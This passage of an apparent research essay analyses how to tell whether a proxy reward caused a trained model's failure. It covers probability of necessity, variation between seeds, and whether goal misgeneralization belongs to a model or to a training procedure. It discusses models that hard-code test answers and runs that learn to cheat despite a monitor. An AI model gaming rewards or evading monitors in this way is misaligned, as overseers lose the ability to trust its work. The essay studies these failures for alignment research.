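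The proxy reward raises the failure rate by 40 points whether the rate goes from 20% to 60% or from 50% to 90%, but the conclusions about a single model differ. In the first case, the reward was more likely than not to have been necessary for the failure. In the second, the probability that it was necessary could be slightly above or slightly below 50%. Tian and Pearl write that courts have often held a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. They show that this rule is cautious, because the probability of necessity must be above 50% if the risk more than doubles, but can also be above 50% if it doesn't, as in the second case.

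### Can other evidence settle a single case?

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) considers lawsuits over a drug's side effects. It concludes that even the best possible data on a treatment's effects leave some uncertainty about a single case. Reducing that uncertainty further requires an assumption or another kind of evidence.

A common assumption is that the suspected cause never prevents the outcome, which for the coding model would mean that no seed fails only with the intended reward. The probability of necessity then equals the lower limit, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. But the assumption can be badly wrong for training runs. In the first section's invented table of four seeds, seeds 1, 3 and 4 hard-code on more than 20% of tasks only with the proxy reward, and seed 2 does so only with the intended reward. The failure rates are 75% and 25%, so assuming no prevention gives a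 probability of 67%, but the proxy reward was necessary for all three failures in its arm. Runs with different rewards soon diverge, so even when a reward raises the overall risk, some seeds will probably fail only with the other reward.

Evidence about the steps between cause and outcome can also help. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that such evidence can narrow the limits only modestly, even under ideal conditions. Unlike doctors, developers can save every attempt that a model makes in training and score it again with the intended reward. If no score changes, the intended reward would have led to the same weight updates and, with all randomness fixed, to the same model, so the proxy reward can't have caused the failure.

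The saved attempts are much less useful once a single score differs, because from then on the model would have had different weights and written different programs, which the developer never saved. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) discusses this problem for systems that generate their own training data. Changing one training event also changes the data the learner collects later, so any account of the event's effect has to include those changes.

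A more direct approach is to repeat the failing run with the intended reward and the same random choices. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do something similar to find out how removing training examples affects a model. They point out that earlier methods could only predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how a specific model would have behaved. They therefore fix the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice, so that the same training data always produce the same model. They then predicted how removing a random 1% of the training examples would change the errors of a language model, Gemma-2B, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual values.

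If fixing the seed made reinforcement learning reproducible, one extra run would show whether the failing model's seed also fails with the intended reward. But even if it didn't fail, that might not be enough to blame the proxy reward. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one initial weight by the smallest possible amount altered the final model about as much as choosing a new seed. If a change that small would also have prevented the failure, the weight's original value was as necessary to the failure as the proxy reward was.

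Suppose the failure rate is 60% with the proxy reward and 20% with the intended reward, and any change to a run, however small, amounts to a fresh draw. A model that failed with the proxy reward would then have succeeded 80% of the time with the intended reward, and 40% of the time with the proxy reward and one weight altered. These success rates differ only by 40 points, which is p₁ − p₀, the average effect that the developer already knew.

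All these calculations assume that the failing model is a typical product of the proxy arm. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show what can go wrong otherwise. In an experiment, 1.6% of patients given a drug die, compared with 1.4% of patients not given it, so the drug seems to explain only one death in eight among those who take it. But Mr. A chose to take the drug himself. Outside the experiment, half of the patients choose to take the drug, and 0.2% of them die, compared with 2.8% of the others. Overall, 1.5% of these patients die, although only 1.4% would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The drug must account for the extra 0.1%, and the patients who took it and died make up exactly 0.1% of the total. The drug therefore caused every one of their deaths, including Mr. A's. (In this example, terminally ill patients avoid the drug.)

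The same problem arises if the developer chose the released model from several candidates or trained it before changing the tasks. The failure rates from the new comparison then describe a different group of models, so limits calculated from those rates may not apply to the released model.

### What variation between seeds implies about the cause

Earlier experiments show that a reward can be at fault even when only some seeds fail, and that every seed can fail in the same way even when training didn't teach that behaviour.

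| | The reward was right | The reward paid for the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds disagree | Ramanauskas and Şimşek: some agents choose the green line, others the yellow gem | *Steering RL Training*, penalty with a 90% accurate monitor: one run in three learns to cheat |
| Seeds agree | Langosco and colleagues: all ten seeds show the unintended preference | *Steering RL Training*, loophole open with no countermeasure: all three runs learn to cheat |

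In the run where the model learned to cheat despite the 90% accurate monitor, the reward was clearly at fault, because cheating still earned more reward on average than an honest wrong answer. Chance affected only whether the model discovered this within the training time. Variation between seeds therefore shows that the training procedure doesn't determine the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the reward favoured the failure.

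Agreement between seeds is also hard to interpret, because all the runs share the same network design, learning algorithm and often the same pretrained model. Any of these can make an unintended goal easier to learn than the intended one, even if both would earn the same reward in training. Every run then learns the easier goal. D'Amour and colleagues expect a structural failure to appear in every run, but these shared features can make a non-structural failure appear in every run too.

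In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, for example, the agents agreed on the yellow gem partly because the backgrounds were textured. When the backgrounds were black, their choice depended much more on each agent's colour channel, although the reward and the goal object were the same.

To test whether training required an unwanted behaviour, the developer can check how well a model that behaves as intended scores on the original training tasks. One way to get such a model is to train the failing one further on a few situations where the intended and unintended goals conflict. If its score on the original tasks doesn't drop, those tasks were compatible with the intended behaviour, and the seeds agreed because of a shared bias. A lasting drop suggests that the original reward favoured the unwanted behaviour, although the extra training may also have damaged the model's other abilities.

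### Is goal misgeneralization a property of a model or of a training procedure?

How much variation between seeds matters depends partly on whether goal misgeneralization is a property of one trained model or of the learning algorithm that produces it. Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues define it for one trained model, with good reason. Users interact with one model, and the harm it does doesn't depend on how other runs would have turned out. A developer can also observe that a model is competently pursuing the wrong goal without training another, which may not be feasible for the largest systems. Ilyas and Engstrom likewise argue that people often want to know about an individual model rather than the class of models that a learning algorithm produces.

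Treating a failure as a property of the training procedure makes the most sense when asking what caused it. *Datamodels* (2022), which predicts a model's outputs from its training data, studies the distribution of models that an algorithm produces, because changing only the seed can drastically change a model's behaviour. Developers can also change only the procedure, for example by choosing a new reward or more varied tasks, so they need to know how a change affects the models it is likely to produce.

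Ilyas and Engstrom's analysis of prediction error makes the limits of such knowledge precise. Let f be the result of a training run and f̂ a prediction made from the training set-up alone. Then

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f

Better knowledge of the procedure can reduce the first term but not the second. Let f be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. If 60% of runs fail, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A theory of the reward cannot predict individual failures with a mean squared error below 0.24 unless it also takes the seed into account.

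A definition based on the procedure needs a failure rate above which the procedure counts as misgeneralizing, and any threshold is arbitrary. If it were 10%, the one agent in 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line would not count as a case of misgeneralization, although it was highly competent and its training reward was right. The failure rate also depends on how the developer draws the random choices, as D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic forecasts did.

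A third approach, used in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, is to work out what the training objective permits. Suppose rewards per level run from 0 to 1, and the intended and proxy goals conflict in only 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly then has an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average, the objective permits that agent. The researchers state that they prove only that goal misgeneralization is possible and don't model inductive bias. Their theorem would hold whether every run produced such an agent or none did, so it identifies training objectives that carry a risk but doesn't estimate the size of that risk.

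These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each suits a different question. The definition for a single model is the right one for deciding whether a released model is safe to use, but it is misleading to treat the label "goal misgeneralization" as a finding about the cause. The label implies that the model's training reward was right and that its behaviour in the new situation is wrong, and a developer can establish both by studying that one model. The claim that a different reward would have made the failure less likely is about the training procedure, and testing it takes many runs.
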